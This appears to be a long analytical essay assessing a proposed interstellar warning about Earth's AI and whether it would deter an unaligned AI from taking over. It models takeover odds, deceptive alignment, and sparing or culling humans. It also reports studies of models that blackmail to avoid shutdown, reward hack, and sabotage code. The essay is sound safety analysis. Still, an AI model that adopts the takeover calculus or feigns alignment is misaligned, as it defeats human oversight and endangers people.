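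The senders could reduce this risk by saying that the instruction also covers any defense against the AI, including one that appears to come from them. But people who survived a takeover could then never send useful software to potential allies. The instruction is also hard to combine with a request for help, because listeners who wanted to respond would look forward to further messages from Earth, and the AI could send them.

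### If Earth's AI turns out to be safe

Miller and Turchin concede a loss of credibility, which would matter most if people succeeded in aligning their AI. They expect that, by the time anyone could respond to the warning, Earth would have a superintelligence that could speak for humanity far better than people can. If they are right, the warning would already have discredited that superintelligence.

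A listener who heeds the warning by refusing every program from Earth avoids the hostile ones but also loses the helpful ones. Suppose the chance that Earth's AI is hostile is 10%, and ruin is 99 times as bad as help is good. For a listener who would otherwise have run the program, refusing it avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 and gives up an expected gain of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the warning does eleven times as much good as harm. If ruin is only as bad as help is good, the expected loss avoided falls to 0.1 while the gain given up is still 0.9, and the warning does nine times as much harm as good.

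Most societies would presumably consider destruction much worse than missing out on foreign software, so the loss of credibility alone seems a weak reason not to send the warning. Earth would also lose little for a long time. If its AI offered to trade with a civilization 100 light-years away, an answer would take at least 200 years to arrive.

The senders could reduce the loss further by warning listeners about programs and designs without telling them to distrust everything. Listeners who obeyed the do-not-run instruction could still read a mathematical proof on paper or look at pictures of Earth, but they would have to refuse software, machine designs and probably recipes for medicines. Some danger would remain, because a superintelligence might also be able to manipulate listeners through plain text.

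The distrust would probably end when the listeners developed an AI that could examine Earth's programs for them. It could last far longer in societies that had decided never to build one, which may include most of the listeners a warning could help. A society that always refused programs from Earth would never find out that they were safe. Spence noticed a similar problem in job markets, where employers can keep a mistaken belief about applicants who never appear, because they get no data to correct it.

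### Whether silence would look selfish

Miller and Turchin reply that silence could look like "selfish concealment", but whether it would depends on what listeners expect to hear. Economists have studied when silence should make people suspicious. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. If a seller could easily prove that a car works and chooses not to, buyers reasonably assume that it doesn't.

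Listeners could judge Earth this way only if they knew that people had seen the danger coming and could have warned them. They would also need some reason to expect a warning, but humanity has searched for other civilizations and heard nothing, and listeners elsewhere probably have too. Suppose that 2% of considerate civilizations ever send such a warning and that selfish ones never do. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that Earth was selfish would raise that estimate to only 50.5% after hearing nothing.

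Listeners could also explain silence in other ways. The Space Review reports two explanations for why we have not heard from other civilizations. Douglas Vakoch, who favors sending messages, thinks they may be waiting politely for others to say they want contact. Pessimists think these civilizations may be quiet out of fear.

The reply is stronger for hidden observers who can read the internet, because they would know that people had discussed a warning and decided not to send it. But these observers would already know about the danger, so people would not have concealed it from them. A civilization that survived an attack might also learn of the decision from Earth's records, but too late for its good opinion to help anyone here. For ordinary distant listeners, a warning is far more likely than silence to damage Earth's credibility.

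### Listeners with nothing to lose

A civilization that is likely to die without help would have reason to ignore the do-not-run instruction. Turchin proposed that nobody should ever run an alien program, but in the same paper he describes a civilization with a 1% chance of surviving on its own. It receives a program that has a 50% chance of saving it and a 50% chance of killing it. Running the program makes survival 50 times as likely.

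If survival is all that matters, listeners should run a program whenever the chance that it is friendly exceeds their chance of surviving without it. Turchin's civilization should therefore run any program that is less than 99% likely to be hostile. If a dangerous planet were five times more likely than a safe one to send a warning, receiving it would raise the civilization's estimate that the program is hostile from 50% to 83%. Running the program would still give it a 17% chance of survival, compared with 1% otherwise. The warning would change its decision only if a dangerous planet were 99 times more likely than a safe one to send it, which is hard to imagine because frightened people on any planet might send such a message.

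Miller and Turchin apply similar reasoning to humanity, using an argument by Christiano. If people are about to build an unfriendly superintelligence, running a program from a misaligned alien AI makes things no worse, since they are doomed regardless. If the aliens succeeded in aligning their AI, it might be the only thing that could save them. Christiano also suggests that people who didn't know which civilization they belonged to might prefer a friendly alien AI to take over Earth rather than let an unfriendly one destroy it. Miller and Turchin conclude that listening for such a message would then have positive expected value.

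They are therefore asking aliens to follow a rule that they think humanity might be right to break. The two positions can be consistent, because Christiano's argument concerns a sender who might well have succeeded, while the warning concerns a planet whose inhabitants expect to fail. Someone could sensibly accept a stranger's program and still advise strangers to refuse Earth's. But that supports telling listeners that programs from Earth are unusually dangerous, which is a weaker claim than saying they should never run one.

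Turchin's calculation also counts only the survival of the civilization that runs the program, not that of others the program might reach. If the desperate listeners were about to build a hostile AI of their own, their neighbors were already in danger, and running another hostile program may add little to it. But if they were dying of a plague or a war, they would have harmed no one outside their planetary system, and running the program might turn their planet into a new source of attacks.

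The warning could even make listeners more willing to run a program from Earth. Suppose they think they have an 80% chance of surviving alone, and that the program has a 30% chance of being hostile. They refuse it, because its 70% chance of being friendly is lower than 80%. A warning that doubles the odds of hostility raises the chance that the program is hostile to 46%. But they also learn from it that a civilization much like theirs expects its own AI to destroy it, and they are about to build one too. If this lowers their estimate of surviving alone to 50%, they should now run the program, since it has a 54% chance of being friendly.

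The senders could add an exception for civilizations that are otherwise certain to die. A hostile AI would then only need to persuade listeners that they were in that position, and it could cite the warning as evidence.

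## Whether the warning would change what an unaligned AI does

Even if the warning is too faint, obscure or easy to doubt to help anyone on another planet, it might still achieve Turchin's main goal of making an AI on Earth behave better. An AI that thought someone might have heard the warning could decide not to seize control of Earth, or it could seize control but spare the people here.

### How much the warning shrinks the prize

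The argument about takeover fits into a short formula. Let *V* be what the AI gains if a takeover succeeds, *L* what it has left if the takeover fails, and *S* what it gets by staying put. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pV* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is more than *S* when

*p* > (*S* − *L*) ÷ (*V* − *L*)

Suppose a successful takeover is worth *V* = 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0 because people would delete the AI, and not attempting one is worth 0.5. The AI should then attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 50%. A warning that slows its later expansion reduces *V*. If *V* falls by 1%, to 0.99, the threshold rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.99, or about 50.5%, so the warning stops only an AI whose chance of success is between 50% and 50.5%. If all chances of success from 0% to 100% are equally likely, the warning changes the decision in one case out of 200.

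| Value of staying put | Threshold with no warning | Prize cut by 1% | Prize cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 5.05% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50.5% | 55.6% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 90.9% | 100% |

An AI that expects people to shut it down soon has little to lose, so the warning hardly affects it. Making cooperation more attractive would work better, and people could do that without a transmitter. In the middle row, raising the value of staying put by 0.01 lifts the threshold to 51%, twice the increase from cutting the prize by the same amount.

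Even a 1% cut is probably far too large. A paperclip maximizer needs matter, and almost all matter is uninhabited. On the earlier middle estimate of 0.3 vulnerable civilizations among the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, the AI could capture only about 3 in a trillion of the galaxy's systems by signal. A captured civilization would be worth more than its own matter, because it would also serve as a base for further expansion. But ships would reach the same region eventually, so the AI mostly loses time. If ships travel at half the speed of light and the civilization is 1,000 light-years away, they arrive 1,000 years later than a signal would. Suppose that for each year of delay the AI loses a billionth of everything it could ever reach, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of range. The prize then shrinks by a millionth, and the threshold rises from 50% to 50.00005%.

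An impatient AI would mind the delay more but care less about distant planets it could capture. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a planet that took 1,000 years to capture would be worth about 1/23,000 as much as one it could have today.

The argument is stronger if interstellar ships are impossible, because radio would be the AI's only way out of the solar system. But the warning could protect only those who heard it. Listeners who looked at the Sun once during a year-long campaign would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of looking at the right time. Even if the AI's whole prize depended on capturing such listeners, the warning would reduce the prize by about 0.05% and raise the threshold to 50.03%. An AI could do this calculation, since Turchin wants the broadcast to be public and its power and schedule would be easy to find.

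### Whether the AI would have to wait

Miller and Turchin think the 5-million-year wait for a reaction from Andromeda reduces what an AI would gain in the short term by destroying humanity. They add that AIs might put off deciding how to treat people until they know whether aliens received the message.

This gives the AI no reason to delay the takeover itself. It could seize Earth first, then wait for an answer with much better telescopes. Controlling Earth would also give it 5 million years to prepare for whatever the answer was.

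The argument makes more sense as a reason to keep people alive. Killing everyone may be hard to reverse, and an AI that spares humanity can still do it later. If keeping people alive takes few resources, a small chance that they will matter to somebody could be enough reason to do it. Five million years of survival would be a very good outcome for people, since it is more than 15 times as long as our species has existed.

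But the AI would wait only if it expected to learn something, and it would learn very little from silence. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that someone in Andromeda could receive the message, and a 1% chance that such a civilization would answer in a way the AI could detect. After 5 million years of silence, its 10% estimate would fall only to 9.9%, so it might as well decide at the start.

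The AI can also learn something about distant civilizations without waiting for a reply. Light that left Andromeda 2.5 million years ago is arriving now, and a civilization strong enough to worry a superintelligence is probably old. If such a civilization there had done anything visible on a large scale by the time that light left, the AI could look for signs of it now. It would need to wait for the full round trip only to see how a civilization responds to this particular message.

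### A galaxy that stays silent

Miller and Turchin hope that the uncertainty in a reverse dark forest, where civilizations mostly keep quiet, would act as "a subtle alignment mechanism" on every AI.

Silence from other civilizations can at most keep an AI as uncertain about their existence as it was before it listened. Suppose the AI starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the galaxy has other inhabitants. If inhabited galaxies are silent half the time, hearing nothing lowers its estimate to 33%. If they are silent 99% of the time, the estimate stays just under 50%. If they are always silent, the AI keeps its original estimate, which might already be low. Sandberg and colleagues based their estimate of a 99.6% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy mainly on the absence of visible settlement, and radio silence doesn't change that evidence.

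Astronomers have detected no signals from other civilizations, so an AI on Earth will be uncertain whether it has hidden rivals even if people send no warning. The warning could at most persuade other civilizations to stay quiet for the benefit of planets they will never visit, and humanity would have to break its own silence to send it. Uncertainty might also make an AI more aggressive, since an AI that suspects it has hidden rivals has a reason to claim territory before they do.

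### Favors for an AI that treats people well

The reciprocity rule matters most once an AI has taken over, because it is meant to give the AI a selfish reason to treat people well.

The idea resembles a three-sided deal that Turchin described in *Message to Any Future AI*. People build the AI, the AI looks after them in return for its existence, and remote observers, who might be aliens, treat its conduct as evidence of whether they can trust it. Turchin suggests that the AI could imitate a benevolent one using a millionth of its resources. For an AI that controlled the galaxy, this would be the output of about 100,000 stars, enough for people to live very well whatever the AI's motives were.

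The deal could make sense for the AI if treating people well takes only a millionth of everything it hopes to gain. Suppose the goodwill of a powerful civilization would be worth 1% of that total. Treating people well is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of earning that goodwill. The chance is exactly 1 in 10,000 if there is a 1% chance that the AI ever meets such a civilization, a 10% chance that the civilization can find out how the AI treated people, and a 10% chance that it cares.

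But the broadcast could change only the last of these numbers, the chance that a civilization cares, and only among civilizations that heard it. If 1 in 1,900 heard it and all of them adopted the rule, that chance would rise from 10% to 10.05%.

An AI might also worry about observers who would prefer it to exterminate people. Turchin replies that this possibility doesn't cancel out the possibility of observers who want humanity spared, because an AI that has spared humanity can still exterminate it later. This is a good reason for the AI not to rush into killing everyone, but a weaker reason to give anyone a pleasant life.

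Sparing people could also be much riskier for a new AI that has not yet secured its position, because it has more to fear from them than a galactic one does. Turchin estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for such an AI than doing without the atoms in human bodies. He advises it to make itself indestructible instead of starting a war, since mass killing would increase resistance. A rebuttal to the 2023 *Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a letter also addressed to a future machine, recommends keeping only a few thousand people in a space habitat. It argues that they would provide nearly all the benefits that the letter promises, while billions of free people could sabotage supply chains or build a rival AI. An AI could claim that this satisfies the reciprocity rule unless the senders define what it means to treat creators well, and they would have to define it in a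 language in which "never" is hard to express.

Enforcement is another problem. The civilizations that a warning could protect are too weak to reward or punish a superintelligence. Those strong enough to do so have presumably formed their own views on how to treat other civilizations' AIs, and a short message from a young planet seems unlikely to change those views.

The aliens would also need to know what had happened to people here. A telescope 100 light-years away might show that something had covered the Sun with collectors, but not whether people on Earth were happy. The AI could send films of contented humans, real or invented. The *Appeal* suggests that aliens who met humans might be able to tell survivors from copies the AI had made later, but the aliens would have to come here or have the AI bring people to them.

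People's promise in return, to treat other civilizations' AIs by the same rule, is also hard to believe. People can't keep it if an AI has taken over, and if they are still in charge, the decision will belong to a later government or an aligned AI that never agreed to it. Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal had the same problem. He promised that if people ever created a friendly AI, it would run copies of hostile ones in simulations and switch off any that destroyed humanity. Turchin notes that a hostile AI might not believe Nelson would ever be able to do this. The AI's reward under the reciprocity rule is even less certain, because it depends on listeners who have promised nothing.

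Finally, the rule conflicts with the rest of the message. An expanding AI would most like its neighbors to run its program, but neighbors who followed the do-not-run instruction would refuse. They would refuse even an AI that had treated its creators perfectly, unless they could tell it apart from one that had killed its creators.

### If the AI might be in a simulation

Besides aliens, the AI's audience might include whoever is simulating it. According to the simulation argument, if advanced civilizations run many detailed simulations of their own past, most minds that seem to live in a time like ours are in a simulation. Turchin wants the AI to suspect that it is being tested in one. He puts the chance that it is in a simulation at 50%, the chance that the simulation tests its behavior at 10%, and the chance that the test is mainly about how it treats its creators at another 10%. Multiplying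 these gives 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the millionth of its resources that the AI would use to be benevolent.

These numbers are guesses, but Turchin says the AI only needs to give them some small weight. Donald Hobson, who commented on an early version, objected that an AI that cares only about real paperclips should ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation. Nothing it does in a simulation produces a real paperclip, so it should act as though the world is real. Turchin answers that real aliens might be watching, and that someone might release a copy of the AI into the real world only if it passes the test. The second answer is a good one, since it gives an AI that wants real paperclips a reason to pass. But the rebuttal to the *Appeal* points out that an AI that took this kind of threat seriously could never safely act on its own goals, and advises the AI to take the risk.

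Miller and Turchin have also written directly to the supposed simulator, in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*. They suggest that the simulator created our world to study the AIs it might meet in space. They argue that it should keep people running because they could find its blind spots and help it practice diplomacy. They also mention that aligned alien AIs might judge it by how it had treated a biological civilization.

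None of this requires transmitting the warning, because a simulator could read a draft on someone's laptop. The simulation also might not include any aliens to receive a transmission.

### What the AI could work out for itself

An AI clever enough to take over the world can presumably think about aliens without help. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be simulators, old civilizations, superintelligences elsewhere in an infinite universe, or gods. They might share norms even if they couldn't communicate, because each could predict what the others would do. A new superintelligence would then have selfish reasons to respect these norms, and Bostrom expects it to be much better than people at working out what they are.

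If Bostrom is right about the cosmic host, the AI will reach the conclusion that Miller and Turchin want, or a better one, without reading their message. A radio message won't create a host if he is wrong and none exists. *What can we say about the cosmic host* questions his assumptions about what motivates advanced AIs, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would think alike. The reciprocity rule relies on similar assumptions.

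The host might not take humanity's side either. Bostrom suggests that it may want people to build superintelligence and may care more about how cooperative the new AI is than about its goals. If misaligned AIs tend to want the same thing, a host made up mostly of them might prefer ours to be misaligned too. A misaligned AI that reasoned carefully about aliens could therefore conclude that they would be on its side.

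A reader of the letter to the simulator raised the same objection, asking how a superintelligence that runs simulations to learn about aliens could fail to infer what the letter says. One author replied that it might be running trillions of simulations and ignoring nearly all the details, so writing the letter slightly improved the odds. That may be true of such a simulator, but an AI on Earth would have only one civilization's writing to read.

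The best available defense of the warning is Turchin's reply that a superintelligence will also be very uncertain about aliens in its early stages. Elsewhere he describes a "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. Such an AI might well be strong enough to attempt a takeover before it has thought everything through. But it could learn about possible aliens by reading about them. The broadcast adds the chance that some civilization has learned something new.

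That chance is small because the civilization would have to be both powerful and unaware of the danger from Earth. In the discussion of Miller and Turchin's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone replied that a society might have found AI too dangerous to build and assumed that everyone else had stopped as well. A critic doubted that all the civilizations old enough to matter would have made that mistake. If the AI estimates a 1% chance that at least one such society is within range, and a 1 in 1,900 chance that that society noticed the broadcast, the probability that the warning alerted anyone is about 1 in 190,000. An AI that already estimates a 1% chance of dangerous neighbors has little reason to change its plans because of such a small probability.

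### Hurrying and pretending

One reader thought the warning might make an AI hurry, because if listeners begin to prepare as soon as the warning reaches them, each year the AI delays gives them another year to prepare. This is possible in principle, but the effect is as weak as the deterrent. Suppose an AI would have a 60% chance of success today and a 65% chance next year. It should wait unless it would lose more than about 8% of what it stands to gain by delaying, and the losses from delay in the earlier calculations are all far smaller. The AI could have a much stronger reason to hurry if the campaign alarmed the public enough to bring in stricter controls on Earth, since it might act before they took effect.

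A more serious risk is that the AI would pretend to be aligned, although Turchin counts the extra pressure to seem aligned as a benefit. If the AI pretended forever, people would lose little. But if it pretended only until it was strong enough to take over, the extra effort would earn it trust and access. In the example with a 50% threshold, cutting the prize by 1% raises the threshold to 50.5%. If better pretending raised the AI's chance of success from 50% to 51%, that chance would exceed the new threshold, and the AI would attempt a takeover it would not have attempted without the warning.

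The campaign could help if it made people harder to fool, but that benefit would come from the attention on Earth.

### What text about AI does to the models that read it

Miller and Turchin also hope to influence the AI through its training data, which would include the text of the warning. Researchers have recently tested the related claim that AI systems behave more like the AIs described in their training data.

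Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then shape its behavior in post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small model that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each version trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For two versions, about 1% of the text was invented documents about AIs that behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between two actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown.

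| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices on topics the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The examples of aligned AIs had a much larger effect than the examples of misaligned ones, and some of that effect remained after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on examples of aligned AIs still made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Oddly, the version trained on examples of misaligned AIs was also better aligned than the ordinary one after post-training.

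Larger models show the same pattern. Anthropic found that some of its Claude models would blackmail engineers in staged tests to avoid being shut down. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this conclusion. A model that post-training had not prepared for a situation seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to act as AIs usually do in such stories. One model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

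They then trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on fourteen million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehavior. A larger collection, which also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that started out better aligned than others remained so through further training.

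An earlier experiment gave weaker results. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by violating the intent of a task. They trained one set of models on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, without showing how to do it, and another set on documents that said Claude never did it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first kind of document and fell from 4.7% to 3.5% with the second. But realistic post-training removed almost all of the increase in the worst behavior and left only small differences in other behavior.

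So Miller and Turchin are right that text about AI can affect how an AI behaves, but their own text may not. Their post is about 2,000 tokens long, so it would take 7,000 copies to match the smaller set of stories that Kutasov and colleagues used, and nearly 3 million to match the invented documents that Tice and colleagues added to each model's training. Heavy press coverage might supply millions of tokens, but these would be scattered through a far larger body of text, whereas the stories made up a separate stage of training.

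The warning's content is also a problem because most of it describes an AI that destroys its makers and deceives its neighbors, the kind of story Anthropic blames for the blackmail. Years ago, in *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin worried that a young AI might read the existing literature on AI risk as recommendations. Judging by the evidence from Tice and colleagues, one more frightening story would probably do little harm, but it would not do any good either. The reciprocity rule is the part most worth keeping, because it describes an AI that looks after its creators.

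Even that part might teach the wrong lesson, because it gives a poor reason for behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues found that good reasons made training examples much more effective. Training a model on examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced misbehavior from 22% to 15%, while adding the AI's reflections on its values and ethics reduced it to about 3%. The reciprocity rule's reason is that powerful strangers may be watching, and a model that learned this might behave well only while it believed they were.

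These experiments also test something different from what Miller and Turchin propose. The models seem to have picked up a character from the text they were given, and nobody tested whether an argument about distant aliens had persuaded them. Researchers could test that fairly cheaply by training one model on documents about the warning and another on the same documents without the aliens, then comparing how the two treat people in simulated takeovers.

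It is also unclear whether such effects would last in a superintelligence. Tice and colleagues tested models far less capable than the best ones, using simple questions with two possible answers. Anthropic says in *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter account of its results, that nobody knows whether these methods will keep working as models become more capable. The methods have not solved the problem in current models either. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents.

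### Publishing instead of transmitting

An AI can read the warning without anyone sending it into space. Miller and Turchin's post has been online since November 2025, so developers may already have trained models on it. Turchin's earlier letter relied on publication alone, which he estimated improved humanity's chance of survival by about 1%. He gives no calculation, and the figure looks far too high for one document among billions. But if publication can have that much effect, transmitting the warning would add little.

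Someone who wants to influence future AIs through what they read would do better to write many stories in which an AI treats people well for good reasons, and to persuade developers to train on them. Developers can add such stories late in training. Tice and colleagues found that the final model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time when the stories appeared only in the last 1% of training before post-training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout.

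Transmitting the warning has one advantage over publishing it. An AI that controlled Earth could delete every copy of a published text and silence everyone who had read it, but it could not stop a radio signal that had already left, or eliminate the chance that someone had heard it. A stronger transmitter and a clearer message would raise that chance, perhaps enough to matter. The AI could safely ignore a broadcast that almost no one could detect.

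## How listeners might act towards Earth

Anyone who detected the broadcast could help people, attack them or do nothing. Their distance from Earth would limit what they could do in time.

### When a response could arrive

A warning takes *D* years to reach a listener *D* light-years away, and a radio reply takes another *D* years to come back. A ship or projectile traveling at half the speed of light takes 2*D* years to reach Earth, so if it is launched as soon as the warning is received, it arrives 3*D* years after the warning was sent.

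| Where the listeners are | Earliest radio reply | Earliest ship or weapon at 0.5*c* |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the solar system | Within hours | Within days |
| Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years | 2035 | About 2040 |
| 50 light-years | 2127 | 2177 |
| 100 light-years | 2227 | 2327 |
| 300 light-years | 2627 | 2927 |
| Andromeda | In 5 million years | In 7.5 million years |

Nobody knows when a superintelligence will appear. If one takes over in 2032, a radio reply could reach Earth before then only from within 2.5 light-years, and no other star is that close. If the takeover happens in 2047, the limit is 10 light-years, and about a dozen stars are that close. Miller and Turchin think this delay protects Earth because they expect it to have its own superintelligence by the time a response arrives, but an unaligned superintelligence would defend only itself.

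Andromeda is the safest target because listeners there can neither help nor harm people for millions of years. In one reply to the post, the Andromedans use their head start to build defenses and then avenge humanity. If the AI had followed the reciprocity rule and kept people alive, the Andromedans' attack would endanger them too.

### Watchers who are already here

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) discusses the zoo hypothesis, the idea that aliens treat Earth as a wildlife preserve and stay out of sight, perhaps among the asteroids. They would have had time to get here. Explorers moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed, according to a calculation in *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has found any trace of them,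 but the same paper notes that people have barely begun to look.

Miller and Turchin hope that such watchers would treat people better for having tried to warn others. One reason to think so is that the watchers might be waiting for a sign of maturity. Baum and colleagues mention several possible signs, including sustainable development, international unity and starting a program of messages to the stars. A brief warning from one private transmitter would show neither unity nor persistence, so it seems a poor way to demonstrate maturity.

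Baum and colleagues also advise against denying any harm people have done to Earth, because advanced aliens may already know about it and would recognize the lie. This is a reason to be honest in any message that mentions AI, but it is not a reason to send one, since staying silent is not dishonest.

Watchers could also be hostile. In their 2018 paper, Turchin and David Denkenberger consider "berserkers", machines that wait until a civilization crosses some threshold and then attack it. Watchers who wanted no rivals would have to stop people from creating a self-improving AI. If they are waiting for the AI itself, the warning makes no difference, because they will see the AI anyway. If they would attack once they were sure that people were close to creating one and had lost control, the warning might bring the attack forward.

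The warning would be only a gesture to watchers who can read the internet. It might still matter if they were choosing between disabling a few machines and destroying everyone, since they might see the senders as possible allies. But it could also count against humanity, because people who announce that their work may ruin other worlds and then continue it can't claim they didn't understand the danger. Miller and Turchin admit that they don't know whether watchers would intervene peacefully or by "total annihilation", and the message gives no good reason to expect one over the other.

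### Asking for help

Turchin would like the warning to include a request for help, but in their paper he and Denkenberger give the main reason not to expect much from it. They write that the request would be "a gesture of desperation" unless the helpers are already hiding in the solar system, because a reply from another star would take at least decades and would probably come too late.

Getting an answer to a request would take decades at best. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, estimates that even if the Milky Way had a million evenly spread civilizations, which he calls highly optimistic, they would be about 200 light-years apart. At that distance, a request sent in 2027 would be answered around 2427.

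Help from nearby would have its own problems. Turchin and Denkenberger think that living in a "space zoo" would improve humanity's chances of survival, because its keepers would probably prevent some catastrophes. But people might find the help morally unacceptable if, for example, the keepers took away every computer to rule out a dangerous AI. The keepers might also decide not to help at all, which seems more likely if they have watched people for thousands of years without interfering.

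Miller and Turchin suggest listening as a last resort. Another civilization could have sent advice long ago, so humanity would not have to wait for a message to go out and a reply to come back.

### The dark forest and the Hobbesian trap

Listeners within a few hundred light-years might attack instead. Most fears about METI are that aliens would come for Earth's resources. According to Nautilus, Stephen Hawking worried about species roaming in search of resources, and Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller compared sending messages to advertising a rich planet "lightly guarded by a gullible young species". Korhonen answers that a civilization able to cross interstellar space could get what it needed more safely at home, or from asteroids and uninhabited planets.

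The dark forest, which Liu Cixin's 2008 novel made famous, depends on fear instead. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) calls the underlying problem a Hobbesian trap, in which two sides that would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other. Suppose two civilizations discover each other, and each can hold back or strike. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the civilization making the choice.

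| | The other holds back | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Strike | 9 | 2 |

Peace is the best outcome, and a civilization that is sure its neighbor will not strike should hold back. But if it thinks there is a chance *p* that the neighbor will strike, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) and striking is worth 9(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Striking is better once *p* exceeds one in three. At even odds, striking is worth 5.5 and holding back is worth 5, so game theorists call striking the "risk-dominant" choice. Each side knows the other is making the same calculation, which gives both more reason to be afraid.

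On Earth, rivals can sometimes escape such a trap by talking. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt that talking would work between stars. They follow a school of philosophy that says words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared setting, so learning a completely foreign language requires interaction. Signals exchanged decades apart can't provide that. They conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival, and that even spreading knowledge of where another civilization lives would be dangerous.

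Jebari later reached a more hopeful conclusion with Asker in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024). They argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many more exist undetected. If so many exist and Earth is still here, something may be preventing them from attacking. Two civilizations that reasoned this way would each expect the other to hold back, so neither would have reason to attack.

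### Why striking first is risky

Korhonen compares a civilization that detects Earth to the United States in the late 1940s, which had nuclear weapons and a rival that would soon have them too. As late as 1954, a military study group suggested to President Eisenhower that the country start a war before the Soviet Union became too dangerous. Fear of retaliation was one of the main reasons nobody started such a war.

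He thinks the same fear would restrain aliens. To escape punishment, an attacker has to find every important target, hit them all, destroy the victim's ability to recover and retaliate, and avoid provoking any other civilization that might see the attack. If each step has a 95% chance of success, all four succeed only 81.5% of the time (0.95⁴), leaving an 18.5% chance of punishment. At 90% each, the chance of punishment is 34%.

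Old information makes these steps harder. When weapons from 200 light-years away arrived, the information behind the attack would be at least 400 years out of date. By then the target may have settled other planets or overtaken the attacker. Even a few survivors could become a threat again. Korhonen says that a population of 5,000 growing by 1% a year would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years, which is still a short time for a civilization planning across interstellar distances.

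An attacker also has to consider that a weak-looking civilization might be bait that a stronger one has set to find out who is aggressive. For these reasons, Korhonen considers METI fairly safe. The essay *Colder Wars* argues instead that deterrence will fail in space and first strikes are almost guaranteed.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) shows that the case for striking first depends heavily on third parties. Ten of the 16 earlier treatments it examines assume that everyone knows who the players are, but no civilization could know this about the galaxy. In one example, a civilization is certain that its neighbor will attack it in every later period. Over three periods, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 if it strikes first and 1.91 if it does nothing, a difference of 0.72. But a hidden third party might help a civilization that held back and attack one that struck,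 and in that case restraint could be better by up to 0.9 periods. Striking is therefore sure to be the better choice only if the chance that a third party acts is no more than 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.9), or 44.5%. Over 200 later periods, the limit falls to 3.9%.

Even proof that Earth would become hostile would not be enough for a listener who took hidden observers seriously to decide how to act. Dam's result isn't an argument for restraint either, since a third party could also punish a civilization for holding back.

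### What makes this message different

Listeners would learn from the warning that humans exist, as they would from an ordinary greeting, but also that Earth may soon be the source of an attack on its neighbors, and that humans may be unable to prevent it. This weakens several of the listeners' reasons for restraint.

In the earlier example, a warning five times more likely to come from a dangerous planet raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 36%. If a hostile AI would certainly attack, that increase is just enough to make striking the better choice in the game above. At 10%, holding back is worth 9.0 and striking 8.3, while at 36%, holding back is worth 6.40 and striking 6.48. A warning that only doubled the odds would raise the estimate to 18%, and holding back would still be better.

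Deterrence weakens in the same way. An 18.5% chance of punishment is a good reason not to attack a neighbor that is 10% likely to attack you, but a poor one if that neighbor is 36% likely to attack. A superintelligence might also threaten very advanced civilizations, which Korhonen assumes would leave people alone because people pose no threat to them.

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) gives an extreme example of why a civilization might fear sudden change. Travelers approaching Earth at very nearly the speed of light would see all of human civilization develop in less than a year, so a harmless planet could become a threat almost as soon as they noticed it. An AI that improved itself quickly could surprise even listeners who stayed at home.

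Even kind listeners might attack Earth. Baum and colleagues describe aliens who value every civilization equally but would still destroy one that threatened the others. They think aliens are most likely to do this when a civilization has only begun to expand, and so is still easy to destroy, and when they doubt that it can change course. The warning would give aliens reason to think both conditions apply to Earth.

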